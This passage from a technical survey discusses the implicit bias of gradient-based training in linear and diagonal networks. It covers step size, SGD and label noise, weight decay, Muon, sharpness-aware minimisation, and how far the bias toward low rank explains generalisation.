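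*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) works out what a two-layer diagonal network keeps from pretraining when the problem is sparse. The analysis starts from a fixed nonzero predictor and lets the imbalance between the layers shrink to zero. The network then follows the path that Pesme and Flammarion found, but with different initial scores. Coefficients that pretraining left at zero start with score 0, and nonzero coefficients start with score 1 or −1, according to their sign.

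In the problem β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, an uninformed start leads to (0, 1). If pretraining left β_1 positive and β_2 at zero, the score of β_1 is already 1, so the network immediately refits that coefficient and stops at (2, 0). Only the sign of the pretrained β_1 affects this result, not its size. If pretraining left β_1 negative, its score must rise from −1 to 1. The score of β_2 reaches 1 first, and training ends at (0, 1). In effect, the implicit penalty is zero for an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign, the usual amount for a new one, and double that for one that changes sign.

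Starting from pretrained weights can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the true predictor has s nonzero coefficients out of d, and pretraining has identified all but m of them, with the correct signs and no false positives. Without noise, on the order of s + m log d random examples are enough. Ignoring constants, this is about 190 for d = 10,000, s = 100 and m = 10, compared with about 920 for s log d, the usual order without prior knowledge.

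With noisy data, training has to stop before it fits the noise. Declèves and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian inputs, enough examples and strong enough coefficients, training corrects wrong signs and finds the missing coefficients before it adds any false ones. Their stopping rule needs an upper bound on the number of errors in the pretrained predictor. Irrelevant coefficients that pretraining already switched on may survive, because reusing them carries no penalty.

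## What changes with finite steps, noise, weight decay and other optimisers?

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow on the full training set. Practical training takes finite steps, computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, often penalises large weights, and often uses an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. Some of these changes strengthen the bias toward simple solutions, but one popular optimiser can stop a network from learning its modes in order.

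### Steps too large to follow the flow

For two scalar weights with target s, a gradient descent step of size η turns (a, b) into (a + ηrb, b + ηra), where r = s − ab is the error. While the weights are small and equal, each step multiplies them by about 1 + ηs, whereas gradient flow multiplies them by about e^(ηs) over the same time. For ηs = 0.04, growth is about 2% slower with finite steps, so the plateaus and drops in the loss look almost the same.

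Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for the step size η. Near a minimum, each step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the displacement shrinks only if h is below 2/η. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). At the minima, where ab = s, the sharpness is a² + b². For s = 1, it is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). Gradient flow can end at either point, but gradient descent with η = 0.1 can settle only at the first, because the sharpness must be below 20.

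Finite steps also break the conservation law. Squaring the two updates and subtracting shows that each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r². If the steps are small, the error vanishes before the imbalance changes much. If they are too large, the weights oscillate, the error stays large, and the imbalance shrinks. From (5, 0) with s = 1, gradient flow ends at a point of sharpness 25.1. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 can't settle there. The weights jump back and forth across the valley, and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 9 within five steps. Each jump reduces the imbalance, and after about ten steps the weights settle near (3.51, 0.29), where the sharpness is only 12.4.

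With several modes, a step size can be too large for one mode and small enough for the others. In a balanced two-layer network whose modes evolve separately, a mode of strength s converges only if the step size η is below 1/s. For strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25 and η = 0.27, the two weaker modes converge, while the strongest keeps alternating between about 2.8 and 4.9. As η increases past 0.31, the strongest mode enters longer cycles and then becomes chaotic, and above 0.5 it diverges.

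### How flat a minimum gradient flow reaches

Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, asked how large the step can be in deep linear networks with a single output. Minima can be arbitrarily sharp, because multiplying one factor by a large number and dividing another by it leaves the product unchanged, but their sharpness has a positive lower bound. For whitened inputs and a target vector of length 1, the flattest minimum of a depth-N network has sharpness 2N, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if η is at most about 1/N, or 0.1 at depth 10. (Their loss omits the factor ½, which doubles the curvature.) For other inputs, the limit also depends on the inputs' variance along the target vector. In their experiments at various depths, training failed when the step size exceeded roughly the predicted limit. With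 smaller steps, it succeeded from a wide range of initial scales, even when the initial sharpness was far above 2/η.

They also proved that gradient flow ends at a minimum whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the smallest possible value. That constant depends mainly on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions, and not on width or depth. The theorem covers networks that start from small random weights, under mild extra conditions, and networks whose factors are square and start near the identity. In the small-weight case, every factor ends close to rank 1, with its singular vectors aligned to those of its neighbours, and the factors have almost equal norms. Equal norms keep the sharpness low, as in the two-weight example.

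In their experiments, the final sharpness rose with the scale of the initial weights until it reached 2/η, and then levelled off. During runs that reach 2/η, the sharpness hovers around that value while the loss still falls overall, a regime known as the edge of stability.

This preference for flat minima selects only among factorisations of the same predictor. Marion and Chizat's theorem on gradient flow assumes more examples than input dimensions and a full-rank covariance matrix, so all the minima compute the same predictor. The theorem explains which step sizes work but cannot explain why one predictor generalises better than another.

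### Finite steps as a shifted start

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut worked out how finite steps can change the predictor that a diagonal network learns. At depth 2 with nonnegative coefficients β_i = u_i², one step multiplies β_i by (1 − 2ηg_i)², where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. The logarithm of β_i therefore changes by −4ηg_i, as in the mirror flow, plus a correction of about −4η²g_i², which is negative whatever the sign of g_i. If δ_i is the sum of these corrections over training, gradient descent ends where gradient flow would end if it started from β_i(0)e^(δ_i). Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved the corresponding result at every depth, with a bound on the shift proportional to the largest step size.

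Finite steps therefore act like a smaller initialisation, which usually favours sparsity. But this reduction is larger for coefficients with larger gradients, so finite steps can also make the solution less sparse. Take the problem β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 with both coefficients starting at 0.0001. With step size η = 0.02, the effective starting value falls by about half for β_2 but only 15% for β_1. Training ends with β_1 at about 0.0117, slightly further from the sparse solution than the 0.0100 that gradient flow reaches.

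If the step size η is constant, the convergence proof requires it to be below about 0.0004 for this problem, fifty times smaller than the step that works here. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's experiments also indicate that this condition is stricter than necessary. It is still a large improvement on an earlier analysis of deep diagonal networks, which needed exponentially small steps.

### Gradient noise rises and falls with each mode

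Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. The noise in this estimate, like the gradient, scales with the prediction error and the other weight matrices in the product. The noise in a mode is therefore weak at the start, when the weights are tiny, and at the end, when the error has vanished.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, turned this into one stochastic equation per mode. They approximated SGD by a continuous random process and assumed whitened Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and weights that stay balanced and aligned with the modes. The strength u of a mode then follows its usual equation with a small additional drift and a random term. For batches of b examples, and labels with random errors of standard deviation q, the variance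 of the random term per unit of time is

(η/b) N² (2(s − u)² + q²) u^(4−4/N).

Without label errors, this variance is largest when u = s(2N − 2)/(3N − 2), which is half the final strength at depth 2, 60% at depth 4, and less than two thirds at any depth. A peak in the noise therefore means that the network is partway through learning a mode. Label errors can remove this peak. At depth 2, they remove it for any mode with s below 2q, so q = 0.2 would remove it for the mode of strength 0.25 but not for the modes of strength 4 and 1.

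The noise does not change the order of learning. In an experiment at depth 6 with five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer. The predicted noise peaks also appeared in networks whose weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The equations predict speed less well. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous process took about 30.

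The equations predict that each mode settles exactly at its target by the end of training if the labels are clean. If the labels contain errors, the mode keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about (η/b)(N/2)q² s^(2−2/N). For η/b = 0.001, q² = 0.1, depth 2 and a mode of strength 1, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the mode is clearly recognisable.

### Label noise wears away the imbalance

Corlouer and colleagues' equations assume balanced weights, so they leave out how label noise shrinks the imbalance. As in the two-weight example, each step of noisy training multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r². With clean labels, r goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. If every step adds a fresh random error of ±q to the label, r never stays at zero, so even after the network has fitted the data, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²q². With η = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the imbalance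 halves about every 277 steps. A lazy start, which relies on imbalance, therefore gradually becomes a rich one.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks with one output. At initialization, each hidden unit has an incoming weight vector of length about 1 and a tiny outgoing weight. The noise makes the outgoing weights oscillate, and these oscillations shrink the incoming weights. In a second phase, the incoming weight vectors turn toward the true predictor and the network converges.

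In this analysis, a network of m hidden units counts as lazy until its incoming weight vectors have moved by more than 1/√m. Up to a factor of √(log m), the bound on the time to escape the lazy regime is 384/(η²q²√m) steps, which depends on η and q in the same way as the two-weight calculation. The criterion for escape is weak for wide networks. With 10,000 hidden units, a weight vector of length 1 meets it after moving by just over 0.01. The theorem also requires the true predictor to have length at most m^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for this width.

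Their experiments go beyond the theorem to a nonlinear image network, ResNet-18, trained with 5% to 20% of the labels in each batch replaced at random. These networks kept more of their accuracy after small weights were removed, which suggests sparser solutions.

Diagonal networks show the same difference between noise that fades and noise that persists. Random batches add their variance to the g_i² in the correction above, which lowers the effective start further. If the network can fit all examples exactly, the gradient of every batch vanishes at the end, so the total correction is finite. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's description of the end point extends to this case. Fresh label noise keeps the corrections going. At depth 2, with one example per step and inputs of variance 1, it multiplies the effective start by about e^(−4η²q²) each step. With η = 0.01 and q = 0.5, 100,000 steps reduce it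 by a factor of about 22,000. Label noise can therefore produce the small effective start that the theory of sparse solutions requires, even if the weights start much larger.

### Weight decay penalises a function of the singular values

Weight decay adds the penalty (μ/2) Σ_j ‖W_j‖² to the loss, where ‖W_j‖² is the sum of the squared entries of factor j and μ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike the earlier biases, the bias from weight decay comes from an explicit penalty. Because this penalty applies to the factors, its effect on their product depends on depth.

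To find that effect, we need the smallest penalty with which the factors can produce a given W. For one mode with scalar weights w_1, …, w_N, the inequality between the arithmetic and the geometric mean gives

w_1² + … + w_N² ≥ N (w_1² ··· w_N²)^(1/N) = N σ^(2/N),

with equality when all the weights have the same size. For matrices, write σ_r(W_j) for the r-th largest singular value of factor j. A classical inequality of Horn says that the sum of σ_r(W)^(2/N) over all modes is at most the sum of the products σ_r(W_1)^(2/N) ··· σ_r(W_N)^(2/N). Applying the inequality of means to each product then gives

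Σ_j ‖W_j‖² ≥ N Σ_r σ_r^(2/N).

Balanced factors achieve equality. If the hidden layers are wide enough, minimising the loss with weight decay is therefore the same as minimising

ℓ(W) + (μN/2) Σ_r σ_r^(2/N).

At depth 2, the penalty is μ times the nuclear norm. As we saw earlier, the same sum does not correctly describe the implicit bias, so weight decay and small initial weights can favour different solutions. For example, in the 2-by-2 problem whose diagonal entries are both 1, training without weight decay from a multiple of the identity ends at the identity. With weight decay at depth 4 and a small μ, the best solution is near the matrix of ones. Training from the same start would still not find this solution, because it keeps the factors diagonal.

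Weight decay also removes imbalance. Under gradient flow with the penalty, each difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ shrinks like e^(−2μt) instead of staying constant. The lazy start (10, 0) has an imbalance of 100. With μ = 0.01, the imbalance falls to 1 after about 230 units of time.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

At depth 3 or more, the penalty creates local minima of different ranks. Consider one mode with target 1 at depth 3, where all three weights equal w. Apart from w = 0, the stationary points satisfy w(1 − w³) = μ. For μ = 0.1, these are the learned solution at w = 0.96, where the mode has a strength of about 0.9, and a barrier at w = 0.10. Weights that start above the barrier converge to the learned solution. Weights that start below it shrink to zero, even though the loss including the penalty is 0.5 at zero and 0.145 at the learned solution. Starting from very small weights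 usually encourages low rank, but here it would prevent the network from learning anything.

With several modes, each can be learned or suppressed, so the loss has minima of different ranks. Weak modes are the most easily suppressed. With the same μ, a mode with a target of 0.35 has only a shallow minimum away from zero, and one with a target of 0.25 has none.

Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that SGD can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank, but cannot jump back. The one-mode example shows why. A step on an example with error r multiplies w by 1 − η(μ − wr). Noise may push a learned mode below the barrier. If w then falls so low that wr is below μ for every example in the dataset, each further step shrinks w, whichever example SGD draws. SGD cannot reverse the jump because its noise vanishes along with the weights. Noise of constant size, as in the Langevin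 process that physicists use to model random motion, could still push the mode back over the barrier.

This mechanism can lower the rank after the network has fitted the data. It can therefore remove extra modes that greedy low-rank learning has added, but also a weak mode that belongs to the true map.

### Muon learns all modes at the same speed

Weight decay and SGD still use updates proportional to a gradient. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models, discards most of the information about the gradient's size. For each weight matrix, it takes the gradient with momentum, keeps the singular vectors, and sets all the nonzero singular values to approximately 1.

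Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon with exact singular vectors and no momentum, building on earlier work on the same dynamics. In a two-layer network with whitened inputs and balanced, aligned weights, the gradient for either factor has singular values √σ_r (s_r − σ_r). The differences between these values determine the order in which gradient flow learns the modes. Simplified Muon replaces them all with 1, so √σ_r increases at a speed of 1 for every mode until σ_r reaches s_r. The weakest mode finishes first because its √σ_r has the least distance to cover.

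The three modes in the earlier example all grow from a strength of 0.001 to 0.19 by time 0.4. Their effective rank is then 3, the maximum, at a point where gradient flow would have one dominant mode. The plateau also disappears, because the steps near the origin are as large as anywhere else.

An experiment on a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output suggests that the final weights also depend on the optimiser. All the tasks shared a 64-by-64 hidden matrix, and a rank of 4 was enough to solve them. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD ended with a matrix of approximately rank 4, while Muon's matrix had a much higher effective rank.

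### How noise can bring the order back

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that the loss of order is a property of Muon with exact gradients. For a single mode, setting the singular value to 1 means keeping only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign is correct only slightly more often than not, and its average is 0.08. For a gradient of 0.2, the average is 0.16. The noise makes the average update roughly proportional to the gradient again. A gradient of 10 would still give an average of 1, so this works only where the noise is larger than the gradient.

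They derived the average motion of a two-layer network under the usual assumptions of whitened inputs and balanced, aligned weights, with Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. For strong noise, and in a suitable unit of time, each mode follows

dσ/dt = √σ (s − σ).

The table gives the times to half strength from a start of 0.001. Each column has its own unit of time, so only the order and the ratios within a column are comparable:

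| Mode strength | Gradient flow | Muon, exact gradient | Muon, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.68 | 1.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.32 | 3.27 |

Noise restores the order, but the stages overlap. When the strongest mode is half learned, the second has reached 19% of its final strength, compared with less than 1% under gradient flow. A smaller initialisation does not separate the stages, because √σ is large enough near zero for every mode to leave zero in a bounded time. At depth N, √σ becomes σ^(1−1/N), so adding layers makes the stages more distinct. As N grows, the equation approaches that of two-layer gradient flow.

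Simulations of small-batch Muon showed longer delays between the modes than this equation predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that their noise model is too simple, because it spreads noise evenly over all directions, while real batch noise has low rank. They also show that the averaging argument holds for symmetric noise with infinite variance, because each update is bounded.

Under the same averaging, training a depth-N diagonal network from a vanishing balanced start minimises Σ_i |β_i|^(1+1/N), whereas gradient flow minimises the ℓ1 norm. For the problem β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, the result at depth 2 is (0.22, 0.89), which lies between the least-squares solution (0.4, 0.8) and the sparse solution (0, 1). At depth 20, β_1 falls to about 0.000001. In an experiment at that depth, sign descent on the full dataset fitted the data with a dense vector, while sign descent with small batches or added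 noise recovered the five true coefficients.

In transformers, the measured effect of batch size on effective rank varies. For a vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, the effective rank of one product of attention matrices was about 42% higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. For a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the summed effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed step size, and by 0.3% when the step size grew with the batch. Rank rose in both models, as predicted, but the increase in the language model is too small to suggest a major change in the solution.

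Small batches do not always restore Muon's bias. Dragutinović and colleagues also used random batches in the experiment with the shared hidden matrix, and simplified Muon still ended at a high effective rank. This is consistent with the theory of Jacobs and Burkholz, in which noise restores the order only if it is strong relative to the gradient.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation can start with minor features

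Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) explicitly searches for flat minima. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies SAM on diagonal networks trained for classification with the logistic loss. SAM approaches the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent at depth 1, but it can take a very different path at depth 2.

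They analysed a single example with label 1 and positive inputs x_1, x_2, …, and gave both layers the same initial weights w_j. After a change in the unit of time, the coefficient β_j = w_j² grows at the relative rate

2x_j (1 − ρx_j/n), with n = √(2 Σ_j x_j² w_j²).

Without SAM, ρ is zero and the coefficient of the largest input always dominates. With SAM, the correction is stronger for larger inputs and matters most when the weights are small. For the input (1, 2), with ρ = 1 and initial weights of 0.6, n starts at 1.90, so β_1 grows at a rate of 0.95 while β_2 shrinks at a rate of 0.22. The growth of β_1 raises n, and once n passes 3, β_2 grows faster than β_1 and eventually dominates. With more inputs, the largest coefficient can belong first to the smallest input, then to the intermediate ones, and finally to the largest. In the cases that Moon and colleagues calculated, the coefficient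 of a smaller input often became more than ten times as large as that of the largest input before the order reversed.

If SAM drives the loss to zero and its predictor converges in direction, it reaches the same direction as gradient descent, the one with maximum margin in the ℓ1 norm. A theorem about the limit alone would therefore not capture the reversal. Very small initial weights, which help gradient descent find sparse solutions, can make SAM fail. In this example, any start below 0.316 makes both coefficients shrink to zero, and the loss does not go to zero.

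A variant of SAM that shifts every weight by the same amount ρ can also change the final direction. At depth 2, a coefficient whose initial weights are below ρ shrinks to zero. With the same input, ρ = 1, and initial weights of 1.5 and 0.5, only β_2 shrinks to zero, even though the input's second coordinate is twice as large as its first.

The proofs about the path cover only one example and identical layers. Moon and colleagues found similar behaviour with several examples, deeper diagonal networks and random initial weights. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, SAM gave more weight to faint background pixels than gradient descent did. Zhang and colleagues report that SAM also moves networks from the lazy to the rich regime, so a network can leave the lazy regime without learning its strongest features first.

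## Does the bias explain why trained networks generalise?

The argument from low rank to generalisation has two premises. Training from small weights favours product matrices of low rank, and the map that generated the data has low rank, or nearly so. The conclusion is that the trained matrix also predicts outputs that were not in the training data.

The first step holds under the conditions of the earlier sections, mainly small initial weights and an optimiser that lets strong modes grow first. The second is a claim about the world, so no theorem about training can establish it. The conclusion also depends on the data. If the measurements have the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank 2r, at most one matrix of rank r can fit them. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and every measurement of it would be zero, which the property allows only if the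 difference itself is zero. Without such a property, low rank may not determine the matrix. For example, if a whole row is hidden, any multiple of another row completes the matrix without raising its rank.

Even if all three steps hold, gradient descent may not be the reason trained networks generalise. Perhaps almost any weights that fit the training data would predict just as well.

### Signal first, noise later

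With noisy data, the order of learning matters even when every entry of the map is observed. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) calculated the test error of a linear network throughout training in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*. In their setting, a low-rank "teacher" map generates the outputs, random noise corrupts them, and there is one training example per input dimension. The network is therefore trained on the teacher's matrix plus a matrix of noise.

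Suppose there are as many outputs as inputs, and the noise is scaled so that its singular values range from 0 to 2. A teacher mode of strength s above 1 appears in the data with strength s + 1/s. The noise also shifts the mode's directions, so the overlap between the observed mode and the true one is 1 − 1/s². If s is 1 or less, the overlap is zero and the noise hides the mode.

Take 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a single teacher mode of strength 3. The data show it at strength 3.33 with an overlap of 0.89, alongside 99 noise modes. A two-layer network that starts aligned with the data, with every mode at 0.000001, then behaves as follows. The test error is relative to that of the zero map:

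| Time | Signal mode | Strongest noise mode | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.72 |
| 2.46 | 2.67 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 1.63 | 1.1 |
| end | 3.33 | 2 | 11.1 |

At the best stopping point, the training error is still 90% of its initial value, because most of what remains to fit is noise. Training to the end gives predictions eleven times worse than always predicting zero.

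A single-layer model trained on the same data also ends at 11.1, but it learns all its modes in the same proportion. Its test error never falls below 0.92, no matter when we stop training. The difference between 0.92 and 0.21 comes entirely from the order in which the factored network learns its modes.

Lampinen and Ganguli also simulated networks with random initial weights, which reached almost the same minimum test error as the aligned ones, but slightly later. The minimum depended on the teacher's modes and hardly at all on the size of the trained network, so they concluded that any bound on generalisation that ignores the structure of the task will be loose. Their theory also explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than real ones. If we replace the outputs in the example with random numbers of the same overall size, the strongest mode in the data drops from 3.33 to about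 2.09. The network then half-learns its first mode at time 3.5 instead of 2.25.

Early stopping is still a compromise when the teacher has several modes, because by the time the weaker ones appear, the strongest has grown past its best value. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a better method without gradient descent. It keeps only the modes that stand out from the noise and shrinks each to its optimal strength. For teacher modes of strength 3 and 1.5, this gives a test error of 0.31, compared with about 0.36 for the best stopping time.

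Not all of the benefit of early stopping comes from depth. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied models with one output and inputs that are not whitened. In a single-layer model, an input direction of variance λ takes about 1/λ time to learn, and the error it eventually adds by fitting noise is also proportional to 1/λ, so the directions that overfit most are the slowest to learn. Stopping at the right time brought the error within 3% of the error under the best penalty on squared weights, and no method can beat that penalty in their Gaussian setting. They found that depth in a network with one output only changes the learning speed of all directions by a common factor, so the deep network behaves qualitatively like the shallow one.

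The same analysis gives another reason to start from small weights. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some directions contain no data, and training never changes the weights along them. With half as many examples as input dimensions and little noise, initial weights as large as the teacher's double the test error compared with very small ones, however long training lasts.

### Drawing random weights until some fit

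One way to measure how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation is to compare it with randomly sampling weights that fit the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the volume hypothesis as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. If weights that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data, random weights that fit should generalise too.

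Minima can differ enormously in volume in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as wide along each of n weights has 2ⁿ times the volume. The paper cites measurements in which minima reached by training on deliberately wrong labels had significantly smaller volumes than ordinary ones. These measurements make the hypothesis plausible, but they do not separate the effect of volume from that of the training path.

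Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in matrix factorisation, where they could prove results, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* In their main experiments, the true matrix was 5-by-5 with rank 1 and norm 1, and the training data were 15 random measurements of it. Such a matrix takes nine numbers to specify, so the 15 measurements contain enough information to find it. For their random method, guess and check, they drew 100 million sets of weights at each width, kept those whose training loss fell below a threshold, and averaged their errors on the ten unmeasured directions. For the experiments on depth, they drew a billion sets.

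In networks of depth 2, guess and check generalised worse as the hidden layer widened, until it did no better than a single random draw that ignored the data. Gradient descent from small weights generalised well at every width. With the width fixed at 5, guess and check improved as the depth increased from 2 to 10, and approached gradient descent's performance.

Two theorems explain the contrast. As the width grows at a fixed depth, the random product matrix approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. In this limit, for the 2-by-2 problem with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), keeping only the draws that fit the three known entries leaves the fourth as random as before, because the entries are independent. Alexander and colleagues proved this for linear networks and for some nonlinear ones, such as those with tanh units.

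As the depth grows at a fixed width, the random product approaches a matrix of rank 1. A nearly rank-1 matrix with the right three entries must have a fourth entry close to 4. If the true matrix has rank 1 and the measurements have the restricted isometry property, the probability that guess and check generalises badly provably falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the depth. The theorem applies to random products rescaled to norm 1, but guess and check also improved with depth in experiments without rescaling.

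Wider networks need more layers before a random product of their weight matrices is close to low rank. In a long product of random Gaussian 2-by-2 matrices, each extra factor typically halves the second singular value relative to the first. For 5-by-5 matrices, each factor reduces the ratio by only about 13%, and for 100-by-100 matrices by about 0.5%. The networks in the matrix completion experiments of Arora, Hu and colleagues had width 100 and at most four factors, so their random products were far from low rank. Most of the bias in networks of that shape must therefore come from the training dynamics. In narrow networks with many layers, much of it comes from the architecture, and a different way of fitting the data could do nearly as well.

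The experiments on width also favour gradient descent in two ways. First, weights counted as fitting if their training loss was below 0.02, which is a loose threshold because the zero matrix already scores about 0.04. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out better results with a stricter threshold at each width. Second, gradient descent started with weights a thousandth of their usual size, while guess and check drew weights of ordinary size. In a wide network, ordinary draws leave an average squared error of about 0.24 in each unmeasured direction, six times that of the zero matrix. Guess and check cannot use tiny weights instead, because they would almost never fit. Part of gradient descent's advantage is therefore that it can start near zero and still reach a solution.

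Earlier experiments on nonlinear networks disagreed. Alexander and colleagues recount that Chiang and colleagues found random sampling about as good as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work and found random sampling inferior, especially in wide networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that training set size explains such conflicts. They estimated how many weight settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. More data leave fewer ways to fit the training set but generalise badly, so it makes sense that the choice of method matters less.

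Volume does not always predict which solutions training finds. In their review *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) describe shallow networks that classify random patterns. Efficient algorithms do not reach the most numerous solutions in these networks, but appear to end in rare regions where many solutions lie close together.

### Low rank before any training

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, give the architecture more credit. They conjecture that deeper networks favour low-rank features because a greater proportion of their weight space produces such features, whatever the optimiser. They first tested untrained networks, drawing 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers of width 32. For each set, they tabulated the similarities between the network's responses to 256 random inputs and measured the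 effective rank of the table. The rank fell as they added layers, in both linear and ReLU networks.

The pattern remained after training. On an underdetermined regression task, networks of every depth reached zero training error, but the deeper ones ended with lower effective rank. Networks with 4 or 8 layers generalised better than shallower or deeper ones. In linear networks, depth also lowered the effective rank with Adam, with a second-order method and with an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. The effect appeared even in the best of 100,000 random draws, although these draws did not fit the data.

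This is good evidence that the bias is not unique to gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the initial rank determines the final rank. One experiment by Huh and colleagues suggests that it doesn't. They started shallow linear networks from product matrices distributed like those of a 32-layer network, and the shallow networks still ended at higher effective rank than the deep ones. So the way the weights multiply during training matters, as well as the product they start from. The two explanations are compatible, and Huh and colleagues present them as complementary.

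They also tested whether extra linear factors improve predictions on real images. Replacing each layer of a small convolutional network with a product of four linear layers does not change which functions the network can compute, but it raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With products of eight layers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 61.5%. Products of only two layers reached 61.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1% for a nuclear norm penalty and 60.0% for an ℓ1 penalty.

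On ImageNet, using products of two layers raised the accuracy of the 8-layer AlexNet from 57.3% to 59.1%, but that of the 18-layer ResNet18 only from 67.3% to 67.7%. Huh and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement in ResNet34 or deeper ResNets. The gains are also hard to attribute to low rank alone, because the extra layers change the speed of training too.

### When low rank is the wrong guess

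The preference for low rank helps only if the true matrix has low rank. If the true hidden entry in the 2-by-2 problem is 0, the factored network's prediction of 4 has a squared error of 16, while gradient descent on W itself correctly predicts 0.

Too strong a preference for low rank can also worsen generalisation when the true rank is low. Alexander and colleagues repeated their experiments with 22 measurements of a rank-2 matrix. At larger depths, gradient descent found solutions with a lower effective rank than the true matrix, and these generalised less well. With so few measurements, a matrix simpler than the true one could still fit the data.

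Huh and colleagues found a more extreme failure in ReLU networks trained on linear maps of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all the maps, but training loss grew with network depth and map rank. The deepest networks failed to fit high-rank maps even on the training data. Huh and colleagues tried many optimiser settings without success, but could not rule out that another optimiser would work.

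Rare cases are vulnerable for a different reason. They contribute little to the average loss, so the network learns them slowly. Suppose a task has two separate modes, both with a target strength of 1, but 99% of the examples involve only one of them. If both start at 0.001, a two-layer network half-learns the common mode at time 3.5 and the rare one at about 345. For most of that time, the average loss is only 1% of its initial value, so training looks finished even though the network still gets every rare example wrong. Stopping early would leave those errors uncorrected. A mode's strength in the data measures how much learning it reduces the average loss, which may have little to do with how much it matters to the people who use the network.

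Noise can make a weak mode impossible to recover from its own task's data, as in Lampinen and Ganguli's example with strengths of 1 or less. They showed that training jointly on a related task can make such a mode recoverable if the two tasks depend on similar input directions and the other task has a strong signal. If the input directions are poorly aligned, joint training can worsen performance on a task that the network could learn when trained on it alone.

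### The same network with and without the preference

Muon learns modes at equal speed, so comparing it with SGD tests what the order of learning contributes to generalisation. In the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues with seven kinds of input and output, training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. All 49 required the same mapping from four symbols to four output vectors, so a preference for a shared low-rank solution suited the task. The network trained with SGD also gave the correct outputs for the 35 unseen pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon generalised poorly to them.

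A small transformer showed a similar difference. Dragutinović and colleagues trained it to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and then tested it on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it did poorly. However, SGD also failed when they replaced the squared loss with the cross-entropy loss usual for language models. It failed too when they added layer normalisation or the usual fully connected layers. SGD's advantage may therefore not extend to practical transformers.

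The same ordering can favour the wrong feature. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, in a position that revealed the class, and tested the networks on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mostly on the digit's shape and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better. Neither optimiser is safer in general, because SGD learns whichever feature is stronger in the data. When only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, every optimiser reached nearly perfect peak accuracy on digits without it. But on test images whose pixel indicated the wrong class, SGD did better than Muon only while the pixel was faint, and brighter pixels hurt SGD more.

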